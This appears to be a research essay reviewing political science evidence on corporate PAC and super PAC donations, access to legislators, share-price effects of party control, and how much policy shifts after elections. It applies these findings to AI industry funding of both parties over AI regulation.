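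A PAC that gives $60,000 to one party and $40,000 to the other has a gap of 0.2, and a PAC that gives to only one party has a gap of 1. Groups that did little lobbying had an average gap more than three times as large as groups that did a lot.

The two kinds of group also reacted differently when circumstances changed for the same member of Congress. A House member who became a committee chair could expect 35% more from heavy lobbyists but only 15% more from light ones. When spending by the member's opponent rose by about $350,000, light lobbyists raised their giving by 36% and heavy lobbyists by 20%. So even access-seeking donors give more in tight races, probably because a threatened incumbent needs the money more and will do more to get it. Giving in close races therefore doesn't prove that a donor wants to change who wins. Comparing the donor with others, or checking whether it also funds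 challengers, is more informative.

Totals can also hide a preference for one party. The political scientist Thomas Brunell showed in 2005 that business PACs give to both parties but favor Republicans with the money most likely to affect elections. Suppose a PAC gives each party $500,000. Its Democratic money goes to committee chairs in safe seats, and its Republican money goes to candidates in close races. The totals are equal, but only the Republican money is likely to affect who wins. Brunell's finding is in slight tension with Chamon and Kaplan's result that non-partisan PACs prefer safe winners, though a PAC can send most of its money to safe seats and still favor one party with the rest.

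### Employees who object to funding the other side

A company PAC has to raise its money from individuals, many of whom support a party. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, found from real donations and an experiment that employees hold back contributions when their PAC supports the party they oppose.

Li started with 5,284 business PACs and about 270,000 of their donors, using data on elections from 1990 to 2016. These donors had also given directly to Democrats or Republicans, and Li used those donations to identify which party each donor favored. She tested whether a PAC's Republican donors became more likely to give, relative to its Democratic donors, when the PAC moved money toward Republicans. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences all of a PAC's donors alike, such as a better fundraising drive.

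The effect was clear but not huge. On average, donors in the data gave enough for the PAC to list them by name in about 15% of elections. The main estimates imply that when a PAC moves ten percentage points of its giving from Democrats to Republicans, the gap in that rate between Republican and Democratic donors widens by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. A second estimate, based on election swings in the districts each PAC cared about most, was about twice as large. The PAC's own donors are unlikely to have caused those swings.

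If PACs were adjusting to their donors instead, changes in a PAC's giving would follow changes in its donors' behavior. Li found no sign of this in the main analysis, but the analysis based on district swings failed the same check. The smaller estimate is therefore safer to rely on.

In the experiment, Li asked 1,623 people, including 589 known to have given to a company PAC, to imagine two fundraising letters from their employer's PAC. Each letter listed nine invented candidates, two, five or eight of them Republicans, and participants said how much they would give after reading it, from $0 to $5,000. In a 2021 interview on the Facts About PACs Podcast, *Internal Dynamics of Business PAC Fundraising*, Li said that pledges fell by almost 30% as the letters listed more candidates from the party the donor opposed.

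Among the known PAC donors, she estimates that supporters of the two parties responded about equally strongly to the split. About 55% of Democrats would give something if the letter listed two Republicans, but about 39% would if it listed eight. Among Republicans, the share rose from about 41% to 56%. A PAC whose employees are evenly divided would therefore gain about as many donors as it lost by changing its split. The limit matters most for companies whose employees lean one way.

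The experiment used invented candidates and hypothetical donations, and respondents had usually given less than nonrespondents. About three in four employees knew which party received most of their PAC's money, but the correlation between their guesses and the true percentages was only 0.3. In the contribution records, however, donors have become more sensitive to their PAC's choices since 1990. Li thinks polarization and easier online access to records may explain this.

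Google's PAC gives to both parties and generally supports incumbents, as most company PACs do. But about nine in ten Google employees who have made political donations have given only to Democrats. When Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, Google moved more of its PAC money toward them, and some employees objected.

Li describes the PAC's problem with a simple formula:

total return = return per dollar given × dollars raised

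Suppose a PAC with mostly Democratic donors raises $500,000 when it gives 30% of its money to Republicans, but only $380,000 when it gives them 60%. With Republicans in charge, each dollar brings 20% more benefit under the 60% split. That makes the $380,000 worth $456,000, which is still less than $500,000. The PAC does better at 30%, so it will hedge less than its lobbyists would like.

A third possible reason companies give so little, besides free threats and low returns, is that their PACs can't raise much more. The typical PAC in her data spent 98.6% of what it raised in each election cycle, which leaves little to build the reserves that a threat requires.

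Events outside the company can also interrupt hedging. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, CNN asked large companies whether they would keep funding the Republicans who had objected to the presidential election results. *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?*, an article from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that 157 companies announced no change, 87 paused all federal giving and 36 promised to withhold money from the objectors. Pausing all giving, which was more than twice as common as withholding it only from the objectors, let companies respond to the attack without appearing to take a side.

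### Executives and investors who give their own money

In 2013, Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, used PAC contributions to place both PACs and candidates on a left-right scale. Company PACs tend to look moderate on such a scale, but a PAC that gives to whoever is in office will look moderate whatever its managers believe. In 2016, he compared the giving of Fortune 500 companies with that of their directors and executives. He found that personal money, which an executive can give without persuading any employees, followed ideology more closely than PAC money did.

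The close-election results also support this, since individuals and ideological PACs moved much less money to the winner than access-seeking groups did. But their 17-point shift in the House is still large, and some of these individuals surely want access too. Fouirnaies and Hall cite one study that found signs of this among corporate executives and another that found signs among donors whose jobs give them a stake in what a committee does. A company founder may have even more reason to seek access than an employed executive, because much of the founder's wealth is often in the company.

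Technology founders also have unusual political views. For a 2019 paper, David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs and compared them with other groups, including other wealthy political donors. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, social issues and globalization but conservative on regulation. This combination is rare among other wealthy Americans, and the researchers attribute it partly to the founders' values. If the researchers are right, these founders oppose AI rules partly because of their values, not only to protect profits, and meeting with friendly politicians is unlikely to satisfy them.

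Neither party offers that combination. A founder who agrees with Democrats on most issues but opposes AI regulation has a reason to help Democrats who also oppose it, and perhaps Republicans too. But the survey predates ChatGPT and covered many founders, while a super PAC may depend on a few very rich ones whose politics could be quite different.

### How a super PAC with a few wealthy donors should behave

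In their first years, super PACs got about 70% of their money from very rich people. A super PAC like Leading the Future does not face the limit that Li found, because it can raise $100 million without asking engineers for donations. It can also put millions into one race.

A super PAC is poorly suited to gaining access to a committee chair, who cannot take a check from it and, if her seat is safe, does not need its ads. Its money is worth most to candidates who might lose and to incumbents who fear it will support someone else.

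The studies of access-seeking and partisan donors suggest what to look for in each case. The last column of the table is an inference about a donor who cares about one issue and will accept favorable policy on it from either party.

| What to look for | Access-seeking donor | Donor who wants one party to win | Donor who wants light AI rules from either party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | Incumbents, especially chairs and leaders | One party's candidates in close races | Candidates of both parties who favor light rules and might lose |
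| The other party wins the chamber | Moves money to the new majority | Spends to win the chamber back | Keeps roughly the same split |
| A recipient loses a key committee seat | Gives less | Gives more | Changes little |
| A recipient votes for strict AI rules | Keeps giving while she has power | Keeps giving if the party needs her seat | Stops giving or funds an opponent |

Leading the Future's announced plan fits the last column best. Its donors also have business with the government, so they may seek access through other channels at the same time. For example, an executive can give to an issue-based super PAC and also to a party committee or a president's allies.

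Primaries complicate the test because many congressional seats are safe for one party in November, and the real contest for them takes place months earlier within that party. A super PAC that spends $2 million in the Democratic primary for a safe Democratic seat is trying to decide who holds the seat. Researchers who judge a donor's motive by the November margin may mistake the PAC for an access-seeking donor backing a sure winner. They need to check whether the money arrived before the primary and whether the candidate already held the seat.

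### What the records leave out

Campaign records do not show what happened after a donation. Lobbying reports list only the chamber or agency that lobbyists contacted because, under the official instructions, lobbyists leave out the names of individual officials. Researchers therefore cannot match a donation to a particular chair with a meeting in her office. Ansolabehere and colleagues concede that their results are not conclusive evidence that money buys access.

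Surveys have only partly filled this gap. Laura Langbein asked 92 House members in the 1970s how long they spent with lobbyists and estimated that 25 minutes was associated with about $6,390 in PAC money. But a member who enjoys meeting lobbyists may attract more donations for that reason alone. Marie Hojnacki and David Kimball later surveyed 69 interest groups and found, in their main results, that having a PAC made no significant difference to whether a group contacted a given member.

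It is also unclear who is putting pressure on whom. A company may donate to a new committee chair to win her over or to avoid her anger, and Fouirnaies notes that his results fit both explanations. The difference matters for AI policy because a company that donates to avoid punishment may get no lighter rules, only the treatment it would have had if nobody had asked for money.

Donors may also be wasting their money. In *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective*, Milyo and colleagues (2000) doubt that anyone could build a majority in Congress from small PAC checks, and argue that companies have more plausible ways to influence policy. A company might give to every new committee chair for decades because its competitors do, without learning whether it helped. To find out, researchers have to vary whether politicians know about a donation and compare how they respond, as Joshua Kalla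 and David Broockman did with congressional offices.

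## Experiments, close elections and share prices as tests of what money buys

Donors mostly give to politicians they already like, so a donor who gets a meeting might have got it without giving. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of money by controlling what an office knows about its visitors, by comparing companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, and by watching share prices when power changes hands unexpectedly. Their results suggest that giving even modest amounts can get donors meetings with more senior officials, but that one more ally in office adds little to a company's value. Control of a whole chamber matters more to companies, and giving to both parties did not clearly protect them when control changed.

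### Do donors get better meetings?

Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports the first randomized field experiment on campaign money. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought House cosponsors for a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts it found around a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns, and it asked the local representative's office for a 30-minute meeting with them. A third of the offices, chosen at random, received an email that described the visitors as "local campaign donors." The email to the other offices described them as "local constituents." All the visitors were donors, so the offices differed only in what they had been told.

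To make the comparison fair, the researchers sorted the offices into groups of three whose representatives had similar ideology, seniority and environmental voting records, then picked one office in each group to receive the donor email. CREDO sent each office at most two emails and answered questions from a script. Two people who did not know which email an office had received recorded the rank of the official it offered.

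| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) | Chance of a gap this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
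| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Describing a group as donors barely changed its chance of getting a meeting, but made a meeting with a senior official more than three times as likely. The result for senior officials rests on few meetings. Representatives or their chiefs of staff met 8 of the 64 groups described as donors and 3 of the 127 others, while representatives alone met 5 of the donor groups and 3 of the others. Donors very probably got better access, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

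The emails included no names or amounts, and no claim that the visitors had given to that representative. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a summary of the experiment, suggests several reasons why offices responded anyway. Representatives may have hoped to raise money from the visitors, assumed that donors know more about policy, or read the word "donors" as an implicit threat. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for a network like Leading the Future, because a politician who hopes for a donation wants a good relationship with the donor, while one who fears an attack may want only to be left alone.

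All 191 representatives belonged to one party, which Kalla and Broockman do not name but which was almost certainly the Democrats. CREDO is liberal, and its email told each office what the representative's own "base" wanted. The House then had about 200 Democrats and 234 Republicans, so if the 191 were Republicans, about 40 other Republicans would already have cosponsored a liberal group's bill, which is unlikely.

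Gill and Lipsmeyer's model predicts that both parties will grant access to a donor who funds both, and an experiment on one party cannot test that. The visitors also came from a group on that party's side. The experiment therefore does not show how Republican offices treat donors, or how either party treats a visitor who has also funded its opponents. If the offices were Democratic, they also belonged to the House minority, which could do little to advance a bill.

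The experiment provides even less evidence about policy. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman warn against reading much into this, because CREDO ran a deliberately mild campaign. A group that gets half an hour with a chief of staff can make its case but may still not get the policy it wants.

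### Why city records requests gave a different result

In May 2019, researchers emailed one council member in each of 1,392 cities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania and asked for every email the member had received in the past week. In 680 cities the writer claimed to be a frequent political donor, and in the other 712 a frequent voter. Supposed donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely to get a reply and 1.3 points less likely to get the emails, and both gaps could easily be chance. The margin of error rules out a donor advantage of more than about 4 points in the reply rate. Citing the state's public records law and mentioning a lawyer raised the reply rate by 9 points and the share of cities that handed over the emails by 5.

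State law requires cities to answer such requests whether or not the writer is a donor, which leaves officials little room to do a favor. Staff members, who have no campaigns to fund, also wrote most of the replies. No law governs who gets a meeting with a chief of staff, and each meeting takes time that the office could give to someone else. The requests also differed in tone, since CREDO's members wanted to discuss a bill, while the emails to city councils came from a stranger asking to read a politician's correspondence.

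The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to. Kalla and Broockman found no clear increase in donors' chance of getting any meeting, the outcome closest to getting any reply to a records request. Donors did meet higher-ranking people, but a records request has no equivalent of that. Donor status probably helps most when officials have something scarce to give and can choose who gets it, as when an AI company wants a hearing on a draft bill.

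An older experiment is harder to dismiss. In 2000, Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva varied whether a meeting request to congressional staff came from a PAC or a constituent, and the PAC received no preference. The evidence that donors get better access to Congress therefore rests heavily on Kalla and Broockman's experiment, which covered only one party's offices. Kalla and Broockman call for others to repeat it with different politicians and groups.

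### From meetings to votes

If access led reliably to favorable decisions, politicians who received more money from an industry should vote its way more often. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In about three out of four estimates, money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with less support for the donor. These estimates are hard to interpret because donors choose whom to fund. If they give mostly to friends, money will seem to buy votes the donor would have had anyway, but if they concentrate on wavering members, money may seem to have no effect even when it changes votes.

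To reduce the problem, the three researchers followed the same House members from 1978 to 1994. They scored each member from 0 to 100 on how often they voted with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on the bills it cared about. Before adjusting for differences between individual members, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member only with their own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

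A donor who wants different votes therefore has much more to gain by changing who holds the seat, but that is expensive too. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates that an extra $100,000 of campaign spending moves the vote in a typical House race by at most about one percentage point.

Donors may have little leverage because candidates can easily raise money elsewhere. In safe House seats in the 1990s, candidates got 46% of their funds from PACs and 48% from individuals. In races decided by less than 5 points, the PAC share fell to 31% and the individual share rose to 60%, mostly because of gifts under $500. This suggests that candidates who need more money turn to small donors, so a PAC can't get much by refusing to give.

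This argument is weaker for a super PAC. A candidate in a little-followed primary may not be able to raise several million dollars from small donors in the weeks after a hostile network starts advertising. The 1990s data contain no spending of that kind, and Ansolabehere and colleagues say that interest-group money could become pivotal if individuals were less willing to give.

Votes are also the most visible thing a politician does. A member who wants to help a donor quietly can stop a bill in committee or add an obscure clause to one, and neither action shows up in a voting score.

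Researchers can also miss influence by comparing the wrong people. In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, an early draft of their article, Kalla and Broockman describe a donor who funds one legislator but not another. The second legislator treats the donor just as well, hoping to be funded next. A researcher who compares the two legislators will find that the gift made no difference, even though neither would have met the donor without it.

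### What a narrow win is worth to a company

Share prices should reflect every favor that investors expect a company to get, including hidden ones. In a 2020 study, which they summarized for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked at very close elections in which a company had funded only one of the candidates. The winner of such an election is close to random, so companies whose candidate narrowly won should otherwise resemble companies whose candidate narrowly lost. Any difference in how their share prices move over the following days therefore measures what the win was worth to the company.

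According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a company's value rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05% when a candidate it had funded won. The data covered 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010 and nearly 150,000 PAC contributions, and the researchers can rule out an average gain of more than 0.3%. They also tracked betting odds during 119 Senate campaigns and found that companies' share prices did not respond when their candidates' chances improved.

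A small percentage gain can still be a lot of money. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, so a gain of 0.05%, or $500,000, would be an excellent return. For a company worth $1 trillion, the 0.3% ceiling is $3 billion, so the test could miss a very large favor to one of the biggest technology companies.

Share prices might also hardly move even if donations buy something, because donors seeking access often give after the election and so lose little by having backed the loser. The study also leaves out politicians who are sure to win, including most committee chairs, who can do the most for a donor.

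Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections, which fall outside the normal calendar, and estimated a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of company value between donors to winners and donors to losers. Even the low end is more than five times the upper limit that Fowler and his coauthors calculated. But there are few special elections, and a handful of races can distort an average, so Fowler's larger study is the safer guide for ordinary seats.

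The larger study is weak evidence about the current campaign finance system because it covers races only through 2010, the year super PACs first appeared. It also measured small PAC contributions, so its result doesn't apply to a network that spends millions in one race.

### The week control of the Senate changed

In the spring of 2001 the Senate was split 50–50, and Republicans controlled it because Vice President Dick Cheney could break ties. On the evening of Friday, May 18, rumors spread that Senator Jim Jeffords of Vermont might leave the Republican Party. The following Thursday he announced that he would, which gave Democrats control of the Senate's committees and agenda. Hardly anyone had expected the switch, so share prices had not already adjusted to it.

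Jayachandran (2006), in *The Jeffords Effect*, used that week to test whether companies' value depends on which party is in charge. Her sample was 498 of the 500 largest public companies in the United States, and she measured their political ties by the soft money they had given in 1999 and 2000. For each company she calculated:

abnormal return = actual change in share price − change expected from the market's movement that week

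She then estimated how this return varied with gifts to each party. A company that had given Republicans $250,000, the average among Republican donors, lost 0.8% of its value compared with a similar company that had given nothing. Gifts to Democrats went with a gain about half as large, though that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The predicted gains and losses from the switch added up to about $97 billion, or 0.9% of the companies' market value.

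Investors evidently expected policy to depend on which party ran the Senate. This need not contradict Fowler's finding. One more friendly legislator is usually worth little to a company, but Jeffords's seat determined who chaired every committee.

The evidence is limited because it comes from a single event in one week. Donations explain only about 2% of the differences between companies' returns. The result holds when Jayachandran excludes technology companies, whose shares were rising that week for other reasons, but weakens when she starts the measurement period a week earlier. Share prices also reflect what investors expected from a Democratic Senate, which may differ from what the Senate went on to do.

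Ties other than donations show a similar pattern. Marketplace's *Political ties boost bottom lines* (2008) describes research on companies with former Republican lawmakers on their boards, which found that their shares rose by an average of 4% when the Supreme Court settled the 2000 election in George W. Bush's favor. The pattern reversed when Jeffords left the Republican Party. Gaikwad measured how share prices responded to changes in a president's prospects and concluded that the presidency matters more than Congress to the value of politically active companies. Investors in AI companies should therefore care less about the 2026 midterms than about the 2028 presidential election.

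### Did giving to both parties protect companies?

More than six in ten donor companies in the sample had given to both parties. If hedged giving works as insurance, they should have lost less than companies that had backed only the Republicans. Jayachandran's 2004 working paper tests this. Her main estimate assumes that each gift counts separately, which guarantees that money to Democrats offsets money to Republicans. A second estimate lets companies that gave to both parties respond differently. The table shows the abnormal return each estimate implies, calculated from her coefficients.

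| Soft money given in 1999–2000 | If each gift counts separately | If giving to both parties can matter |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| $250,000 to Republicans only | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| $250,000 to each party | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| $250,000 to Democrats only | +1.0% | +0.5% |

In the second estimate, the companies that had hedged did worst. The estimates behind the gap between hedgers and Republican-only donors are statistically insignificant, so this does not show that hedging backfired, but it also does not support the idea that hedging protected companies. The comparison may also be unfair to hedgers, because companies probably give to both parties when they depend heavily on Washington, and such companies could lose from any upheaval there, including gridlock under divided control.

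Jayachandran's rough calculation of what donations earn suggests a deeper reason why hedging might fail. Each dollar of soft money went with a change of about $2,300 in a company's value. She reduces this to $46, because companies give over many years and spend much more on lobbying and other political activity than on soft money. She then compares two explanations:

- **Companies give to change who wins.** One company's money might have a 0.01% chance of deciding control of the Senate. A dollar would then return less than half a cent, and no sensible company would give.
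- **Companies give to buy favors.** Suppose their party has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of delivering. A dollar would then return $11.50, and companies should be giving far more than they do.

Neither fits how companies behave. The return falls to a reasonable level, about 12%, if about 1% of the change in value comes from donations influencing politicians and the other 99% from how well each party's policies already suited the company. Jayachandran chose the 1% as an illustration to make the return plausible and did not measure it.

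If this estimate is roughly right, giving to both parties can be a good investment and still leave a company exposed. The average company in the sample was worth $22 billion, so a 0.8% loss is about $180 million. Donations would account for about $1.8 million of that. A company that had also given $250,000 to the Democrats might get back several times its money and still lose nearly all of the $180 million, because Democratic policies would be no better for it than before.

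AI companies could do better than this if the parties have not yet settled their views on AI and are easier to influence than they were on taxes or energy, or worse if voters start to care about the issue. Share prices would be a poor way to find out, because investors usually see a change of majority coming and because Andreessen Horowitz, a main funder of Leading the Future, is privately held.

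### Super PAC threats remain untested

None of these researchers studied a super PAC that threatens to spend tens of millions of dollars against politicians who vote the wrong way. The CREDO visitors were ordinary donors, and Kalla and Broockman point out that none of the visitors mentioned huge gifts to super PACs. The studies of votes and share prices measure money that companies actually gave. A politician who drops a bill because she fears an ad campaign would appear in their data as someone who received no money and so was not influenced by it.

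Kalla and Broockman expect large donors to get access to politicians even more easily than the CREDO members did. Their early draft gives three reasons why super PAC donors might have influence without giving a politician anything: she may hope to receive their money next, she may want to keep it from going to an opponent, or she may see their gifts to others as a sign of shared concerns. They think the fear that a donor will fund an opponent is strongest among politicians worried about a primary, where a donor who shares their general views may still prefer another candidate.

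This is plausible, but a larger sum does not necessarily bring more influence. A chief of staff risks little by meeting a dozen local donors, whereas meeting the head of a network that has just spent $10 million against a colleague could make the news, and a representative might gain votes by refusing the meeting.

A direct test would compare representatives who held similar views on AI before the network announced its budget. One group would face a primary soon in districts where advertising is cheap. The other would have just won safe seats and have nearly two years before their next primary. If Chamon and Kaplan are right about threats, the first group should move toward light-touch policy after the announcement, even where the network never buys an ad. Besides floor votes, researchers would have to track which bills the representatives cosponsor and which amendments they quietly drop.

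## How much party control changes regulation

Policy in the United States usually changes less after an election than the winners promised, and this was true long before AI companies spent money on campaigns. Light AI rules could therefore survive a change of majority without help from donors. Political scientists have measured how far policy moves when control changes, how often congressional majorities get what they want, and how often lobbyists change policy. Their results are a baseline for judging whether funding both parties adds protection.

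### State laws after a change of party

*Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) gives two contrasting examples of what parties did after winning full control of a state government. Ohio Democrats won the governorship and both legislative chambers in 1948 and passed no major liberal policies in the next two years. North Carolina Republicans completed their takeover in 2012, then cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened abortion rules.

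To see which case is more typical, the three researchers used a yearly score of how liberal each state's policies were from 1936 to 2014. The score draws on nearly 150 policies, from taxes and labor law to the death penalty. One point corresponds to about 14 percentage points in the share of yes-or-no policies on which a state takes the liberal option. In 2010 that share was 17% in Mississippi and 77% in Massachusetts.

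They estimated the effect of party control in two ways. One compares states where a Democrat barely won with states where a Democrat barely lost, the same method that Fouirnaies and Hall applied to donations. The other follows each state over time and adjusts for the direction its policies were already moving. Without that adjustment, Democratic control of a state senate seems to raise the score by 0.27 points, but with it the estimate falls to 0.02. Most of the apparent effect probably came from states that were already drifting left and elected Democrats as they did.

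In the close elections, a Democratic governor raised the score by about 0.03 points in the first year, and the effect hardly grew after that. A Democratic majority in the state house raised it by 0.05, but that gain disappeared by the fourth year, perhaps because voters reacted by electing more Republicans. Both effects have been larger in recent decades. Since 1980, the effect of a Democratic governor has been about 0.06, double the average for the whole period.

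For 2010, the estimate is about 0.04 points a year for each of the governor, the house and the senate, which adds about half a percentage point to the share of liberal policies. The data cover 45 yes-or-no policies for that year, and Massachusetts and Mississippi differ on about 27 of them. At that rate, a party that captures all three institutions changes the equivalent of three-quarters of one policy a year.

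Caughey and colleagues found that the voting records of legislators from opposite parties in otherwise similar seats differ by one to four standard deviations, nearly a hundred times the effect of party control on policy. Democrats' and Republicans' statements about AI, and their votes on bills that fail, may therefore exaggerate the difference between the rules they would enact.

These averages could still mislead an AI developer. Legislatures leave most policies alone in any given year, so a small average can include a large change to one policy. An average change of three-quarters of a policy could be a single strict AI law. The effect of party control was also larger in states where the two parties' legislators voted further apart, and close to zero where they would have voted alike. If Democrats and Republicans in a state agree about AI, control of the legislature will matter little,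 whether donors brought the parties together or found them already in agreement.

Over longer periods, public opinion seems to drive much of the change in policy. Caughey and Warshaw later found that state policy follows residents' views over many years, and that changes in party control account for only a fraction of this, according to Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*. A donor could win over both parties and still see regulation gradually tighten if voters came to want stricter rules.

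### The issues on which the parties split

A single score can blur important differences between issues. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach pointed out in a 2018 study that the statistical method behind such scores classifies policies as liberal based on which states adopt them. In his tests, it gave beer keg registration more weight than some far more consequential laws. He instead sorted 135 state policies into 16 issue areas and, for each area, subtracted the number of conservative policies a state had from the number of liberal ones. This also has a flaw, because it treats every policy as equally important, but readers can see how he reached each score.

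Grumbach compared policy under unified Democratic and unified Republican control in two periods, 1970 to 1999 and 2000 to 2014. The gap between the parties widened in 14 of the 16 areas, including taxes, abortion, guns and the environment, but not in education or criminal justice.

Even a "modest" effect of party control on health insurance can involve many people. Before 2000, party control did not predict changes in the share of a state's residents without insurance. Afterward, unified Democratic control was associated with a fall of 0.75 percentage points and unified Republican control with a rise of the same size. In a state of ten million people, that 1.5-point gap equals 150,000 people. Grumbach and Caughey's team agree that party control matters at least twice as much as it used to, and disagree mainly about whether the resulting effect is large.

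Other outcomes are harder to link to the party in power. *Noisy Retrospection* (Dynes and Holbein, 2020) examined a range of measures of state performance and found no clear, consistent effect of party control in the two to four years between elections. The parties may still pass different laws, since a new law may take longer than that to affect people's lives.

Agreement between the parties may not keep AI regulation light. The most useful comparison is criminal justice, where states run by either party passed laws that lengthened prison sentences, and incarceration grew enormously. Policy changed greatly even though it depended little on which party held power. If voters came to fear AI as they once feared crime, Democrats and Republicans might compete to write the stricter rules.

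None of Grumbach's 16 areas covers technology, so his results do not show how much party control affects AI policy. They do show that agreement between the parties can end, because before 2000 party control predicted little about state policy on many issues that now divide them sharply. Both parties have members who want light AI rules in 2026, but that is weak evidence that both will in 2036.

Donors may also help drive the parties apart. Many interest groups that once worked with both parties now side with one, and groups that fail in Congress have reason to take their demands to the states. Grumbach later found that state legislators respond more to activist donors than to public opinion, a finding he discussed in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. States also copy successful policies only from states that the same party controls. A donor who funds both parties on one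 issue has to work against these pressures.

### How often congressional majorities win

Party control matters even less to what Congress enacts. The political scientists Curry and Lee argue in *The Limits of Party* that most laws still pass with broad support from both parties, even though party leaders now run Congress much more tightly. Their evidence includes a list, published in a 2019 article, of 254 priorities of House and Senate majorities from 1985 to 2016. They compiled it from leaders' opening speeches, the bill numbers leaders reserve for their main proposals, and press coverage, then looked up what became of each item.

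Of 254 priorities, majority parties got most of what they wanted on 50 (20%), some of it on 80 (31%), and nothing on 124 (49%). They did worse over time, even though the parties had become more united.

Most of the successes also needed minority-party support. Only 28 of the 129 enacted priorities with voting data passed over the opposition of most minority-party members in both chambers. The majority party got most of what it wanted on just ten of the 254 priorities while most of the minority and all its top leaders were opposed. Nine of the ten, including the Affordable Care Act, passed when one party held Congress and the presidency. The tenth was a budget rule for Congress, which did not need the president's signature.

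The record since 2016 is somewhat more partisan. Republicans passed a large tax cut in 2017 and Democrats passed a climate and health law in 2022, each without a vote from the other party. Both parties used a budget procedure that lets the Senate act by simple majority. That procedure is meant for taxes and spending, so it is poorly suited to imposing safety duties on AI developers.

The Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027 will face a Republican president. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* covers all 17,663 public laws of that period and estimates that about 30% fewer landmark laws pass under divided control. Benjamin Schneer, whose work goes back to 1789, found a reduction of only a few major laws per term, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns?* The two estimates are fairly close.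 If a unified government would pass ten landmark laws, a 30% drop means three fewer.

This record makes a strict federal AI law unlikely in 2027 or 2028, even if AI companies had never made political donations. It also makes a preemption law unlikely, which is bad for the same companies.

### Whether a new majority undoes old laws

Later majorities in Congress sometimes undo what earlier ones passed. In a 2010 article, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. They separated programs that ended from those that Congress had only renamed or merged. Programs were more likely to end when the party makeup of Congress had changed since their creation.

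A preemption law should be safer than a typical program, which a hostile majority can weaken by cutting its funding. A law that stops states from regulating needs almost no money to stay in effect.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined how long significant laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws were less durable if Congress had passed them under divided government or when the House and Senate disagreed more. Strong, unified coalitions were better able to write laws that protected their policies from later change. Donors who fund both parties might hope for a law that neither party will want to change because both support it, but these findings are evidence against that.

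A preemption law that a Democratic Congress negotiated with President Trump would be a fragile compromise. Each side would probably accept provisions it disliked and try to remove them later. But a later Congress could amend the law without repealing it, and might strengthen preemption instead of weakening it. Together, the two studies suggest that a law one party writes alone is in danger when that party loses power, while a compromise may survive but keep changing. Either outcome would frustrate companies that want one predictable national rule.

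### Why money rarely changes policy

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) drew a random sample of issues, whereas most studies of lobbying start with famous fights, which are unusual almost by definition. They picked organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

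They then grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side," whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides. Typically one side wanted a particular change and the other defended existing policy.

According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, about 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

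*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a campaign that failed in Congress despite wide support and no organized opposition. In 1999 telephone companies set out to end a 3% tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups joined them, including consumer organizations. The House passed the repeal in 2000 with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities, and a last attempt to attach the repeal to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone. Court rulings ended part of the tax in 2006.

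If a powerful lobby had opposed the repeal, its lobbyists would probably have taken credit for stopping it. AI bills can also fail because the Senate calendar is crowded, and the industry's opponents may then blame donations instead.

Money on opposing sides also tends to cancel out. Leech and colleagues found that the two sides of an issue usually had similar resources because rich business groups and poorer citizen groups often ended up on the same side. Banks that tried to stop credit unions from expanding usually lost, despite having far more money. The credit unions had a sympathetic regulator and a small-town image. The balance might not hold in AI policy if the industry network greatly outspends its opponents and few popular groups side with it.

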